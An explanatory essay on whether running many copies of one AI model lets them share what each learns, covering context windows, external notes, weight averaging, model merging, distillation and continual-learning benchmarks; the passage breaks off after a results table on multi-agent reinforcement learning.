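# Whether copying AI models removes the problem of sharing what they have learned

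## What is copied when an AI model is copied?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind Claude and ChatGPT, is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Engineers train its abilities rather than writing them by hand. They run the model on enormous amounts of text and many practice problems, and training software repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. At the end, the company has a file of these numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Training a good chip designer takes decades and produces one expert, whereas a trained model can be working in a thousand places the same afternoon, with equal skill in each.

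Some writers conclude that an organisation staffed by copies of one model would have almost none of the trouble human organisations have in passing on what their people know. Whether they are right depends on what a copy contains. "The AI" is ambiguous here because it can mean the file, the running program or the notes the program keeps.

### The file, the session and the notes

The numbers in the file are the model's *weights*, or parameters. Llama-7B, a small model from Meta, has about seven billion of them. To produce a reply, the program turns the incoming text into numbers and combines these with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions to get a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights therefore determine how the model responds to any input, and everything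 it learned in training, from French grammar to good debugging habits, is stored in them. Ordinary use doesn't change them, so after an agent spends all day on one customer's problem, its weights are exactly the same as they were that morning.

The day's work is stored elsewhere, mostly in the *context*, the text the model is working from at a given moment: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened, and the results of programs it has run. Context has a maximum length, and it disappears at the end of the session unless somebody saves it. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* gives a limit of 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models from 2026. That is roughly 750,000 English words. An agent working around the clock at fifty tokens a second (an assumed but not unusual speed) would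 exceed that limit within a day, because it would write more than four million tokens, without counting anything it read.

Anything worth keeping for longer goes into *external memory*, which is notes or records outside the model that an agent can write to and later read back into its context. Wroblewski (2026), in *Crazy Agent Scale*, reports a talk by Clement Pang, who had spent six months building a system for running large numbers of agents. Pang advised giving agents a specification outside the context that they can search and edit as they work. Some of his long-running agents also retire, so that the software never has to summarize an overfull context. A new agent starts, the two exchange what the new one needs to know, and the old one shuts down. The new agent needs this handover even if it has exactly the same weights.

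A model by itself is a file on a disk and does nothing until it is run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) defines an *agent* as a single continuously running session of a model. The session usually comes with tools, such as the ability to run code or search files. A *copy* is one running agent among several that started from the same weights. The word is a little misleading, because a company with a thousand copies does not need a thousand files. One set of weights, loaded onto a group of chips, can serve many agents at once, each with its own context. As long as nobody alters the weights, copies differ only in the text they work from and the notes they can reach.

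A copy's *role* is the lasting job an operator gives it. The operator can assign a role with just a few paragraphs of standing instructions at the top of the context, as Pang does for his specialists. The role determines what the copy will come across while it holds the job, and so what *experience* it gathers. Experience here means whatever an agent has observed, tried and learned since the copying, wherever it is stored.

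### A thousand copies, six months on

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one model for six months, some in customer support, some in chip design and some in contract law. At the start, every copy has all the skills that training put into the weights, so none has to spend a year catching up with the others, as a new hire might. A support copy and a contract-law copy could swap jobs by swapping instructions, with no noticeable difference in their work.

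The company can also start its copies from a saved context. It could have one agent spend a week with the product manuals and old complaints, save the agent's context, and launch every support copy with what that agent learned. A copy therefore contains all the trained skill plus whatever saved context the operator gives it. No human firm can duplicate a good employee in this way.

The copies then start to differ, partly by chance but mostly because of the work they do. The program usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so two copies given identical text can write different sentences. The copies also learn different things from their work. One support copy learns that a puzzling error message only appears for customers who skipped an update. A chip-design copy learns, after two wasted days, that a testing tool gives false alarms on one type of circuit. A contract-law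 copy learns that a certain supplier always gives way on liability once it has the delivery dates it wants. Each of these facts is in one copy's context or notes, and the other 999 copies don't have it, because it wasn't in the training data and isn't in the weights.

How closely two copies stay related depends on what has happened since they separated. A reader's comment on *AGIs as collectives*, a 2020 essay about large groups of AI systems working together, ranks agents from most to least closely related. The closest are two agents identical down to the last bit. Next come agents with the same weights whose memories branch from a common earlier memory, like support copies started from the same saved week. Agents with the same weights but no shared memory are less closely related, as may be the case for a support copy and a chip-design copy. Then come agents descended from one original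 whose weights differ because one or both were trained further. The least related are models with different designs.

The thousand copies begin near the top of that scale, and how far they move down it is partly the company's choice. If it leaves the weights alone, six months of lessons stay in contexts and notes. If it trains the chip-design copies further on their own work, some of the lessons go into the weights, but then the company has two models where it used to have one. (Averaging the separately altered weights is one proposal for getting back to a single model.)

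Copying a second time doesn't close the gap. The company could put duplicates of its best support copy, including its notes, at every chip-design desk. It would then have many more agents with the same support history, but if it shut down the agents they replaced and threw out their notes, it would lose everything those agents had learned about the testing tool. Copying reproduces one agent's experience, while getting the useful parts of a thousand different histories to the agents that need them is a separate operation. The disagreement is about how hard that operation is.

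### Patel's claim

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel makes the boldest case that AI models will find it easy to share what they have learned. Patel, a podcast host, developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines a company in which every worker and manager is an AGI, an AI system that can do basically anything a person can.

Patel starts with hiring. Firms struggle to find and train talented people, but a firm whose talent is software could copy it. He pictures Google with a million engineers as good as its most celebrated ones, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". Tacit knowledge is know-how that people cannot fully put into words, such as an experienced engineer's sense that a design will cause trouble. In a human firm it is about the hardest thing to pass on, because newcomers mostly have to pick it up by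 working next to someone who has it. A copy has it from the start, because duplicating the weights does not require anyone to explain it. The firm could also afford to train its model far more deeply than it would train any one employee, because it could spread the cost over thousands of copies. And it could duplicate whole teams that already work well together.

If a model has tacit knowledge in its weights, a copy of the model has it too.

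Patel's larger claim is that copies could also merge what they have learned. People cannot copy and paste between brains, he points out, so they spend years and sometimes decades teaching one another. He notes that top achievers in many fields are getting older, maybe because it now takes longer to reach the edge of what is known. In an AI firm, copies would instead pass what they had learned to one another and to a central AI manager through written summaries, direct edits to the weights, or latent representations, the internal numbers a model computes while producing its words. Each AI could then "perfectly mind meld with every other", and the firm would preserve and share every bit of tacit knowledge from millions of copies. Patel expects such firms to grow much larger than today's, because the cost of coordinating people helps keep firms small.

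Patel's essay opens with a label marking it as loose speculation, "25% sure this roughly describes how firms of AGIs will actually work". That figure covers the whole picture, including what he says about management and how firms would evolve, so his probability for the mind meld alone could well be higher. Still, he was guessing about systems that did not exist when he wrote, and anyone who quotes the mind-meld line as a forecast treats it as more certain than he did. Because the label also makes clear that the essay is about AGIs, clumsy sharing among today's agents does not refute it.

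Patel himself expects the copies to specialise, which is a bigger problem for the optimistic view. Facts take so little capacity to store that every copy might as well carry most of them (Llama-7B, he says, already knows more about both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert). Complex skills and tacit knowledge seem to take up much more, so he suspects that different copies would carry different ones. The chip-design copies would then have know-how that the contract-law copies lack, and this is the kind of knowledge that is hardest to write down. The original copying does not help to share it, so the copies would have to rely entirely on merging.

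The opposing claim is that copying determines what the agents know at the start, but not what each of them learns later.

*AGIs as collectives* briefly discusses making many copies of an AI to get more useful work done. If that work produces new knowledge, the essay argues, it is useful to put the copies in contact so that they can share it, and they will need structures and norms for doing so. Anthropic published a similar experiment in April 2026, in which agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings as they went. They closed 97% of the gap between what the weak supervisor managed alone and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had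 closed about 23% in roughly a week. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that there were nine agents and that they shared their findings through a common forum. Although all nine ran on Claude, that alone did not give any of them access to what the others had found that day. How much the forum helped is unclear, since the percentages compare agents with people, not agents with and without a forum. Anthropic also concedes that the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

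### Thirty thousand agents at a time

Companies are already running many more agents than the imaginary thousand. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026), published by Reuters that September. The agents may not all have run on the same version of Claude, so this is not strictly a count of copies.

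*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published in October, found that by August the agents working interactively with staff were putting in six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisations the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which covers the same study. Li and Bye estimate that the computing hardware produced over two years could support many more agents, with tens to hundreds of millions running today's most capable models. They project this from expected shipments of memory chips, and delays in building data centres could push the date back.

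With a handful of agents, a person can read what each one has found and tell the others, but this quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. The company therefore cannot count on an employee to notice when one agent has found something that another needs.

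Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* (2026) reports that when separate teams at a company each build their own agents, the company ends up with five slightly different versions of the same tool, and an improvement to one often never reaches the others. Abnormal sells email security and is describing the platform it built to fix this, so it has some reason to exaggerate the problem. But it also reports that between 30 August and 28 October 2026 its system recorded about 1.04 million attempts to start an investigation that an agent had already finished, and returned the stored result each time. Without that result, an agent would have had to repeat the whole investigation, even if it had exactly the same weights as the agent that did it first.

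## Why does a copy not have what the others learned in different roles?

Whether a copy stores what it learns on the job in its context, in notes or in further-trained weights, other copies don't have it until something transfers it to them. The support agent and the chip designer may have the same weights, but that doesn't give either one what the other has learned.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of how well agents learn from their work, expresses this as a formula. Let θ stand for the weights, s for whatever the agent keeps outside them (notes, saved procedures), and e for the experience available to learn from. Slightly simplified, each step of learning is then

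(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

where U is the procedure that updates the agent. If the weights stay fixed, only s changes. Two copies can start with the same θ and the same s, but different work gives them a different e, and from then on they have a different s as well. What a colleague has learned only enters the calculation if somebody puts it into e.

### Copying the experienced agent

Copying the company's best support agent produces more agents with its support experience, but none with what the chip designer learned. Copying the chip designer has the same limitation. Because each copy is made from a single agent, copying can't produce an agent with both histories.

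A single agent could gain the experience of both jobs by doing them one after the other. For two jobs, that might be worth the wait. But one agent working at the same speed would need 500 years to gain the experience that a thousand copies gain in six months.

Copying only the notes comes closer to sharing what was learned. The company can put the support agent's notes in the chip designer's folder. But the designer still has to read them into its context before they affect anything it does, so it can use only as much of them as it can read.

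### How closely related two agents are

The ranking of agents by similarity in the reader's comment on *AGIs as collectives* has nine steps. Examples from the imaginary company make them easier to follow.

| Step | Relation between two agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical down to the last bit | A support agent and a duplicate made this second |
| 2 | One is a later state of the other | Monday's support agent and the same agent on Friday |
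| 3 | Memories branch from a common earlier memory | Two support agents started from the same saved week |
| 4 | Same weights, no common memory | A support agent and a contract lawyer |
| 5 | One's weights come from training the other's further | A chip designer trained on its own work and an untouched copy |
| 6 | Both sets of weights come from a common ancestor | A further-trained chip designer and a further-trained lawyer |
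| 7 | Same design and training, different random starting weights | Two separate training runs of one recipe |
| 8 | Same design, different training | Two models that share only a blueprint |
| 9 | Different design | Models from two rival companies |

The commenter describes duplicated agents as a branching tree. Nothing needs to be shared along a single branch, because Friday's agent starts with everything Monday's agent had saved. From step 3 on, each agent can have something the other lacks.

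The steps also affect what the agents can pass to each other. Written notes work at every step, even between rival companies' models. A saved context can include the internal numbers the model computed while reading, but generally only an agent with the same weights can use those numbers directly, so this method is limited to steps 1 to 4. At steps 5 and 6, the lessons may be in the weights, and the company would need a way to merge them.

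The scale ranks agents by ancestry, which is only a rough guide to their knowledge. Two agents at step 4 that both answer billing complaints may have more useful knowledge in common than two at step 3 that started from the same saved week but went to different departments.

### Handing over the full record

If an agent can read, each copy could receive the complete record of what all the others saw and did, and nobody would have to decide what matters.

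Suppose each of the 1,000 copies processes 1 million tokens a day, which is modest for an agent that never stops. Together they produce a record of 1 billion tokens a day. Most leading models can take in only 1 million tokens at once, a thousandth of that record. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists this limit for all the latest Claude models, and Google Cloud's *Long context* gives it as standard for Gemini.

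Smaller companies sell models with larger context windows. *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents* (Dotson, 2026) reports a model with a 4-million-token window that went on general sale in December. The South African start-up Refiant launched one with 10 million tokens in July, according to IT-Online. *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory* (Riley, 2026) reports the largest figure, up to 120 million tokens, for a model also from December. That model looks up relevant pieces of a built-in memory rather than working from all of it at once, so the memory isn't quite a context window.

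| System | Capacity in tokens | Time for 1,000 copies to fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini | 1 million | 86 seconds |
| Savant | 4 million | Under 6 minutes |
| Refiant's Protea | 10 million | 14 minutes |
| 0GM-2.0 (built-in memory) | 120 million | Just under 3 hours |

Context windows have grown a lot and will probably keep growing. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) sets out the optimists' version of this argument. Employers often say that a new hire takes six months to become worth the money, and those six months might fit in the context window. At a million tokens a day, six months of one copy's work is about 180 million tokens, which is more than even 0GM-2.0 offers but not absurdly more. For a thousand copies, the total is 180 billion. A window big enough for one worker's experience is plausible fairly soon, but one that holds every worker's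 experience has to grow with the number of workers.

Reading also costs money. If every copy reads every other copy's record, each reads 999 tokens for every token of its own work. This would cost the company about $4 million a day at the $4 per million input tokens that Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 5.5. At the 10 cents per million that Subquadratic lists on its site for Savant, it would cost about $100,000 a day, and rereading text the provider has already processed costs a tenth as much. A rich company may therefore be able to afford the reading, but the context would still lack room for it.

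A defender of the full record can fairly say that most of it is junk, such as repeated instructions, failed attempts and manuals that everybody has read. Suppose 99.9% is worthless. The remaining 1 million tokens a day would still fill a standard window every day, leaving no room for the copy's own work. And somebody has to pick out the useful thousandth, which means handing over a summary instead of the record. (What a summary can carry is a separate problem.)

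### How well models use what they read

The capacity figures also overstate what the models can do, because a model may not make good use of a text that fits in its window. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on texts of up to 1 million tokens. On average, a model's overall score was 24.3% lower when texts longer than 128,000 tokens were counted along with the shorter ones. Claude Opus 4.6's score was only 8.5% lower. The average somewhat overstates the problem, because some models couldn't accept the longest texts and the testers cut out the middle to make them fit.

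Scores fell most on tasks that required finding information. GPT-5.2 fell from 88 to 47 on retrieval and from 75 to 31 on answering questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85 to 50 on retrieval. Google claims retrieval above 99% in its documentation. Both results can be true, because picking out one distinctive sentence is far easier than telling apart several similar passages, as the *ATLAS* retrieval test requires. A chip designer searching a thousand colleagues' records for the one relevant false alarm among hundreds of irrelevant ones has the harder task.

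Results for older models look worse. *CorpusQA* (2026) tested models from 2025 on questions about whole collections of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best at the longest setting, dropped from 80 at 128,000 tokens to 51 at 1 million. Longer texts can also lead models to invent things. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) included questions about things that were not in the documents, and one model, GLM 4.5 Air, made up answers to 3% of them at 32,000 tokens and 12% at 128,000. In a company of copies, an agent that did this could act on a finding that none of its colleagues had made.

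These tests mostly predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. Subquadratic, which sells Savant, reports that it scored 92.6 on a retrieval and aggregation test at 4 million tokens. Businesses seem cautious for now. Subquadratic's chief executive told Dotson that the firms it has worked with typically use only 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million.

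### Which lessons are easy to move

Copies can share much of their experience without sharing the full record of it. For example, one sentence is enough to pass on that a testing tool gives false alarms on a certain type of circuit. A working program runs the same way whichever copy wrote it. A copy that receives a fact, a fix or a program can use it without knowing how another copy arrived at it, and can often check it in a few minutes.

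Judgement built up from many small cases is much harder to transfer to another copy. The contract-law copy, for example, might keep its files from 3,000 negotiations and become good at telling which refusals are final. Each negotiation provides only a little of the evidence, and any rule short enough to write down will leave out most of the exceptions. The copy may not be able to state what its guesses depend on.

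One *ATLAS* result is evidence against this. In the part of the test where a model sees a long list of worked examples and has to handle a new one, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both still scored about 98 with the million-token texts included. So a copy might learn a colleague's judgement from the raw cases, provided they are short, come with the right answers and fit in the context window. Negotiations don't fit these conditions well, because they run to hundreds of pages and it can take years to find out whether the firm gave away too much. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Leading models did well on several of its simpler tasks, mostly at around 128,000 tokens, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder.

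Knowledge of particular people and systems is hard to share because there are thousands of items and they go out of date. Each one is easy to write down (the billing team ignores tickets marked urgent, the old database needs restarting on Mondays), but the copy that learned them can't predict which ones a copy in another role will need later.

### When the problem is small

For plenty of work, this doesn't matter much. If a copy spends ten minutes translating an invoice and the next invoice is unrelated, it has no lesson to pass on. An agent that loses its context at the end of each session and writes no notes also has nothing to share, but then the company doesn't benefit from its experience.

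Copying the most experienced agent works when all the agents have the same role. If 300 copies of a model do customer support for the same product and handle the same complaints, the most experienced copy has probably seen most of what the others have seen. Replacing the other 299 with duplicates of it loses only the things they learned that it didn't.

A stronger objection is that even in different roles, the part that needs sharing may be small. The model already knows contract law, so a copy new to the legal department only needs to learn about this firm, its clients and its suppliers. If that comes to a few hundred pages, any copy could load it when switching jobs. The strength of this objection depends on how much of a new hire's first six months is spent learning the profession and how much is spent learning the firm. The objection looks right for routine work but weaker for senior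 work, where people tend to value judgement that nobody has written down.

### Learning on the job in late 2026

This would be different if models could retain what they learn while working, which researchers call *continual learning*. The long-standing obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, from January 2026, reports that researchers first saw this over 35 years ago and that it still affects large language models. It also quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicting that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way".

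Evidence from later in the year doesn't support him so far. *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, gave agents 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in which later ones build on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments, even with feedback and a second try after a failure. It passed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Failing one assignment kept an agent from attempting the rest, so these figures don't separate an inability to learn from an inability to do the work. Every system in the main test had fixed weights and learned only through what it stored outside them.

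Notes do help, and newer models use them better. When Anthropic tested models on the card game Slay the Spire, letting them write notes to files improved Claude Fable 5's results three times as much as Opus 4.8's. But the gains can be small. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Mistral Large's success rate was 6.4% without memory, 10.3% when it could learn from its own experience and 17.0% when it learned from instruction. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that methods that only rewrite the model's instructions adapt quickly to each new stage but do worse on future tasks.

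Changing a model's weights during use shows some promise. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps training an agent on its own work. They found that this agent forgot less and carried more over to later situations than one learning through its context alone, though they tested only a single task. Companies also have a reason to keep weights fixed. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, the company's Gabe Goodhart says that users trust fixed weights because "if it worked yesterday, it should work today", and that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users.

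Even a full solution would work for only one agent at a time. A thousand copies that each learned by changing their own weights would soon be a thousand different models, at step 6 of the scale instead of step 4. Their lessons would also be harder to get at than notes in a file, which any colleague can open, because nobody can read a lesson about a supplier directly from seven billion altered weights.

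## Can the learning of many copies be combined in their weights?

If the company could combine the copies' altered weights by arithmetic, nobody would need to work out what each copy's changes mean. A program can average two files of weights that have the same layout. If averaging the weights of a copy that does support and a copy that designs chips produced a model that could do both jobs, copies could share experience without explaining it, which is roughly what Patel means by a mind meld.

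### Hinton's trillion bits

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, made the best-known version of this argument. His *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk, describes thousands of identical digital agents that study thousands of different datasets and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. He thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. People can't do the same because every brain is wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain.

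In a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that a sentence carries "maybe 100 bits" (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) and that people are lucky to pass on 10 bits a second. He estimated that two copies of a network with a trillion weights can exchange trillions of bits a second, because they can average all their weights. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes a similar passage from the Big Technology Podcast, in which he says that each copy uses its own data to work out how its weights should change, and all the copies adopt the average change. Copies with a trillion connections, he says, exchange "of the order of a trillion bits".

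These figures measure the size of the message, which is only an upper limit on the knowledge in it. A file of a trillion random digits is just as big but contains no knowledge. A copy's weight changes also have a much tighter upper limit. Training software computes them from the new data and the starting weights, which the other copies already have. Apart from any random choices made during training, the changes can't contain more new information than the data did.

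Suppose a copy processes 1 million tokens in a day and its vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens. Picking out one of 130,000 takes about 17 yes-or-no questions, so the day's text contains at most 17 million bits. A trillion-bit update computed from that text is nearly 60,000 times as large. The amount of new information is lower still, since much of any text is predictable. If the only useful thing the chip designer learned that day was that a testing tool gives false alarms, the update spreads one sentence of useful information over a trillion numbers.

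For a company of copies, averaging weights should also be compared with sending text rather than with human speech, since a copy that doesn't average weights can still send its colleagues a million tokens. If the averaged weights work, averaging has the advantages over text that the receiver needs no room in its context, doesn't have to repeat the training computation, and might acquire know-how that nobody can write down. We can't determine whether the averaged weights work by counting bits.

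### Averaging at every step

Training starts from a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does on some data. The *gradient* of the loss measures how quickly the loss would rise if each weight increased. The software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then calculates the loss and gradient again.

Now let K copies share the same weights w, each with its own batch of data and its own loss L₁, L₂ and so on. After every step they average their gradients:

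w ← w − η × (1/K) × [∇L₁(w) + … + ∇L_K(w)]

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and ∇ is the gradient. The mean of several gradients is the gradient of the mean loss. So if the batches are the same size, the K copies take exactly the step one model would take by training on all K batches at once. Every copy ends the step with the same weights, updated using all K batches.

Hinton is right about this method, and companies train large models across many chips in essentially this way. But it is a method for training one model quickly. The copies keep the same weights throughout, so the chip designer can't spend six months learning separately and end up with weights of its own. At each step, every copy also has to send data the size of the whole model, which for Llama-7B is 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

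The constant recalculation also helps the shared model learn rare lessons. If only one copy in a thousand has seen the testing tool's false alarms, its gradient has a weight of one thousandth in the mean. But until the shared model learns the lesson, that copy's loss stays high whenever the example comes up, and its gradient keeps pushing the weights in the same direction, so the model can learn the lesson over many steps.

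### Averaging after months apart

Copies with different jobs would more naturally train separately and combine their weights occasionally. *Federated averaging* does this. McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2016 to train models on data that stays on people's phones. A server sends out the weights, each copy takes many training steps on its own data, and the server averages the results:

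w_new = (n₁/n) × w₁ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

w₁ stands for copy 1's weights after training, n₁ is the number of examples that copy trained on, and n is the total number of examples across all copies. The server then sends out the new weights, and the next round begins.

If each copy takes only one step on all its data before the server averages their weights, the result is the same as averaging gradients. If the copies take a second step before averaging, the result is generally different. The chip designer calculates its second gradient using the weights from its own first step, while pooled training would have used the averaged weights. The longer the copies train separately, the further their average can end up from what one model would have learned from all the data.

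A model with a single weight is enough to show how badly this can go. Let its output be w², let the correct output be 1, and let the loss be

L(w) = (w² − 1)²

One copy trains to w = +1 and another to w = −1, each with a loss of 0. Averaging their weights gives w = 0, where the loss is 1. Further training from there makes no progress, because the gradient, 4w(w² − 1), is also zero at that point. The two copies had learned the same thing but stored it in incompatible ways.

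A large network can compute the same outputs from many different arrangements of its weights. For example, swapping two of its internal units, along with their connections, changes the arrangement but not the outputs. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) explains that models trained from different starting points need their units matched up before they can be merged.

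Averaging weights is much more likely to work for copies of one model, because their units start in the same order. Suppose two copies of the one-weight model start at 0.8, and one stops at 0.9 and the other at 1.1. Their losses are about 0.036 and 0.044, but their average, 1.0, has a loss of 0 because their errors are in opposite directions and cancel. The loss curve is shaped like a bowl near w = 1, so the loss at the average of two weights there is never higher than the average of their losses.

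Averaging weights often works in real networks too. Hitit and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2018 on averaging weights from different points in one training run, and to a 2020 finding that variants that share part of their training can usually be averaged with negligible loss. The company would have to average its two copies and test the result to find out whether this still works after six months of separate work in chip design and contract law.

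### Merging specialists

*Model soups*, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, average several further-trained versions of a model. The following year, Ilharco and colleagues published *task arithmetic*, which works with weight differences. If W₀ is the original model and W₁ the version trained for job 1, the difference is ΔW₁ = W₁ − W₀, and the merged model is

W_merged = W₀ + λ × (α₁ΔW₁ + … + α_nΔW_n)

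The α values set how much of each specialist goes in, and λ scales the whole sum. A company with a thousand copies would have trouble choosing these values. If each α is 1/1,000, a change that only the chip designer made enters at a thousandth of its strength, and a single merge, unlike averaging at every step, has no later steps that could strengthen it. If each α is 1, every lesson goes in at full strength, along with every other change to the weights. A thousand changes of equal size in unrelated directions add up to a change about 32 times (the square root of 1,000) as large as any one of them, and the merged weights may then be far outside the region where adding changes works.

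The changes can also conflict, which is called *interference*. Suppose one skill has the loss (w − 1)², which is lowest when the weight w is +1, and another has the loss (w + 1)², which is lowest when w is −1. The best compromise is 0, where each skill has a loss of 1. A network with spare weights could store the two skills in different places, but when specialists train separately, nothing stops them from changing the same weights. TIES, a method that Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, reduces interference by dropping each specialist's smallest changes, taking a vote on whether each weight should go up or down, and discarding the changes on the losing side. This seems sensible for removing noise, but in a company of copies it could also discard what the one chip designer who found the fault had learned.

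The largest set of experiments comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*. They trained specialists in nine fields, five in mathematics plus physics, chemistry, biology and programming, and tested 10,866 merged models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. On average the loss closely followed the formula

expected loss = L∞ + A/(k + b)

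where k is the number of specialists merged, b is a small constant, and L∞ and A depend on the size of the model. With b set to zero, merging five specialists removes 80% of the loss that merging any number of them could remove beyond the first. Wang and colleagues did find that most of the gain had arrived by the fifth or sixth. Larger models were easier to merge, and merging came close to the performance of a single model trained on all the fields together.

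This is more encouraging for a company with nine departments than for one with a thousand copies that have each learned something different. In the theory behind the formula, L∞ depends only on the average of the specialists' changes, so adding more specialists brings the merged model closer to what that average can do. The theory gives no reason to expect the merged model to keep what only one specialist learned. The experiments used at most nine specialists, so any conclusion about a thousand is extrapolation.

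Hitit and colleagues tested merging on a collection of models closer to a real company's, where training can overlap or conflict. They took four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, collected 12 publicly available further-trained versions of each, and merged between 2 and 12 at a time. Of the six merging methods, only task arithmetic reliably produced a model better than both the base model and the best single version. The gain was generally under 1% averaged over 16 tests, and the newer methods designed to reduce interference mostly produced models that stayed close to the base model. The tests measured general ability, so a merged model could have kept more of the specialized skills of the versions merged into it than the averages show.

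*Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from adapting specialist models before merging them, so that their changes would conflict less. It merged five specialists, one each for instruction following, programming, mathematics, safety and multilingual reasoning. With each specialist's score in its own field set to 100, the best merged models averaged 102.9 when built from Llama and 104.6 when built from Google's Gemma, so a single model could slightly outperform the five specialists on average. That average could still hide a loss in one field. The fields were also broad and had established tests, unlike knowledge of a particular supplier's habits.

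Instead of merging, a company that owns all its copies' records can pool them and train one model on them. *Selecting and Merging* (2025) compared the two approaches on finding names of people, places and the like in text. Merging the specialists' weights did worse than training on the pooled data in the fields the specialists had trained on, but generally did best in new fields. This fairly narrow result favours pooling for a company that wants to preserve what each copy learned in its own department, since those departments are like the fields the specialists had trained on.

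### Training one model on everyone's work

Pooled training works best when the model sees all the departments' data mixed together. Training on chip design in January and contract law in February risks catastrophic forgetting. In the example of the colliding skills, training on the first skill moves the weight to +1, and training on the second then moves it to −1, where the first skill's loss is 4. The loss used in the second round measures only the second skill, so it doesn't reflect this damage.

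The usual precaution is to mix old examples with the new ones, so that damage to an old skill raises the loss. The company then has to keep examples from every role and pay to train on them again. Hitit and colleagues cite several studies in which merging also helped models retain earlier knowledge during further training.

*Distillation* trains a single new model to reproduce the outputs of several others, so their weights don't need to be combined. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularised it in 2015 as a way to get the knowledge of several networks into one. The company would give each specialist a large set of tasks from that specialist's job, record the outputs, and train the new model on them. It can record the words each specialist writes, but it is better to record the probabilities the specialist gives to every possible next token, because these also show which other tokens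 it rated as likely.

Distillation works in the one-weight example, where averaging failed. The copies at +1 and −1 both output 1, so a new model trained on their outputs learns the same answer from each and can settle at either value. The specialists don't have to share a design. Wang and colleagues trained their nine specialists on solutions written by a different model, DeepSeek-R1, to 93,700 problems in mathematics, 82,000 in programming and 20,000 in each of the three sciences.

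Those numbers also suggest the limits of distillation. The new model learns only what appears in a specialist's answers to the tasks somebody chose. If none of the tasks involves a customer who skipped an update, the new model doesn't learn what the support copy learned about that error message. Somebody must also decide which specialist to imitate when a task falls between two jobs, and the new model will pick up the specialists' mistakes along with their skills. In his abstract, Hinton calls imitating outputs "a slow and painful process" for passing knowledge between brain-like machines that can't swap weights. Digital copies whose weights have drifted too far apart to average are in a similar position, although they can produce examples much faster than a human teacher.

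### One set of weights for all roles, or one for each?

The company may not want a single model at the end, and could instead give each role its own weights. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, compared sharing one set of weights across roles with giving each role separate weights. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems. They trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training makes the successful outputs more likely. To give each role separate weights, they trained a small add-on for it, called an adapter, on top of a base model that didn't change.

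They tried three ways of dividing the work. In the first, a generator writes an answer and an evaluator either accepts it or sends it back. In the second, three agents answer independently and an aggregator settles on a final answer. In the third, a planner proposes an approach, three workers attempt the problem, and a synthesizer writes the answer. Every role received the same reward, which depended only on whether the final answer was right. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems that the middle-sized model solved. In the last three rows, each role has its own weights.

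| Arrangement | Before training | Best result after training |
|---|---|---|
| One model working alone | 25.9 | 49.9 |
| Generator and evaluator | 28.7 | 57.6 |
| Three voters and an aggregator | 31.2 | 50.9 |
| Planner, three workers and a synthesizer | 32.1 | 55.5 |

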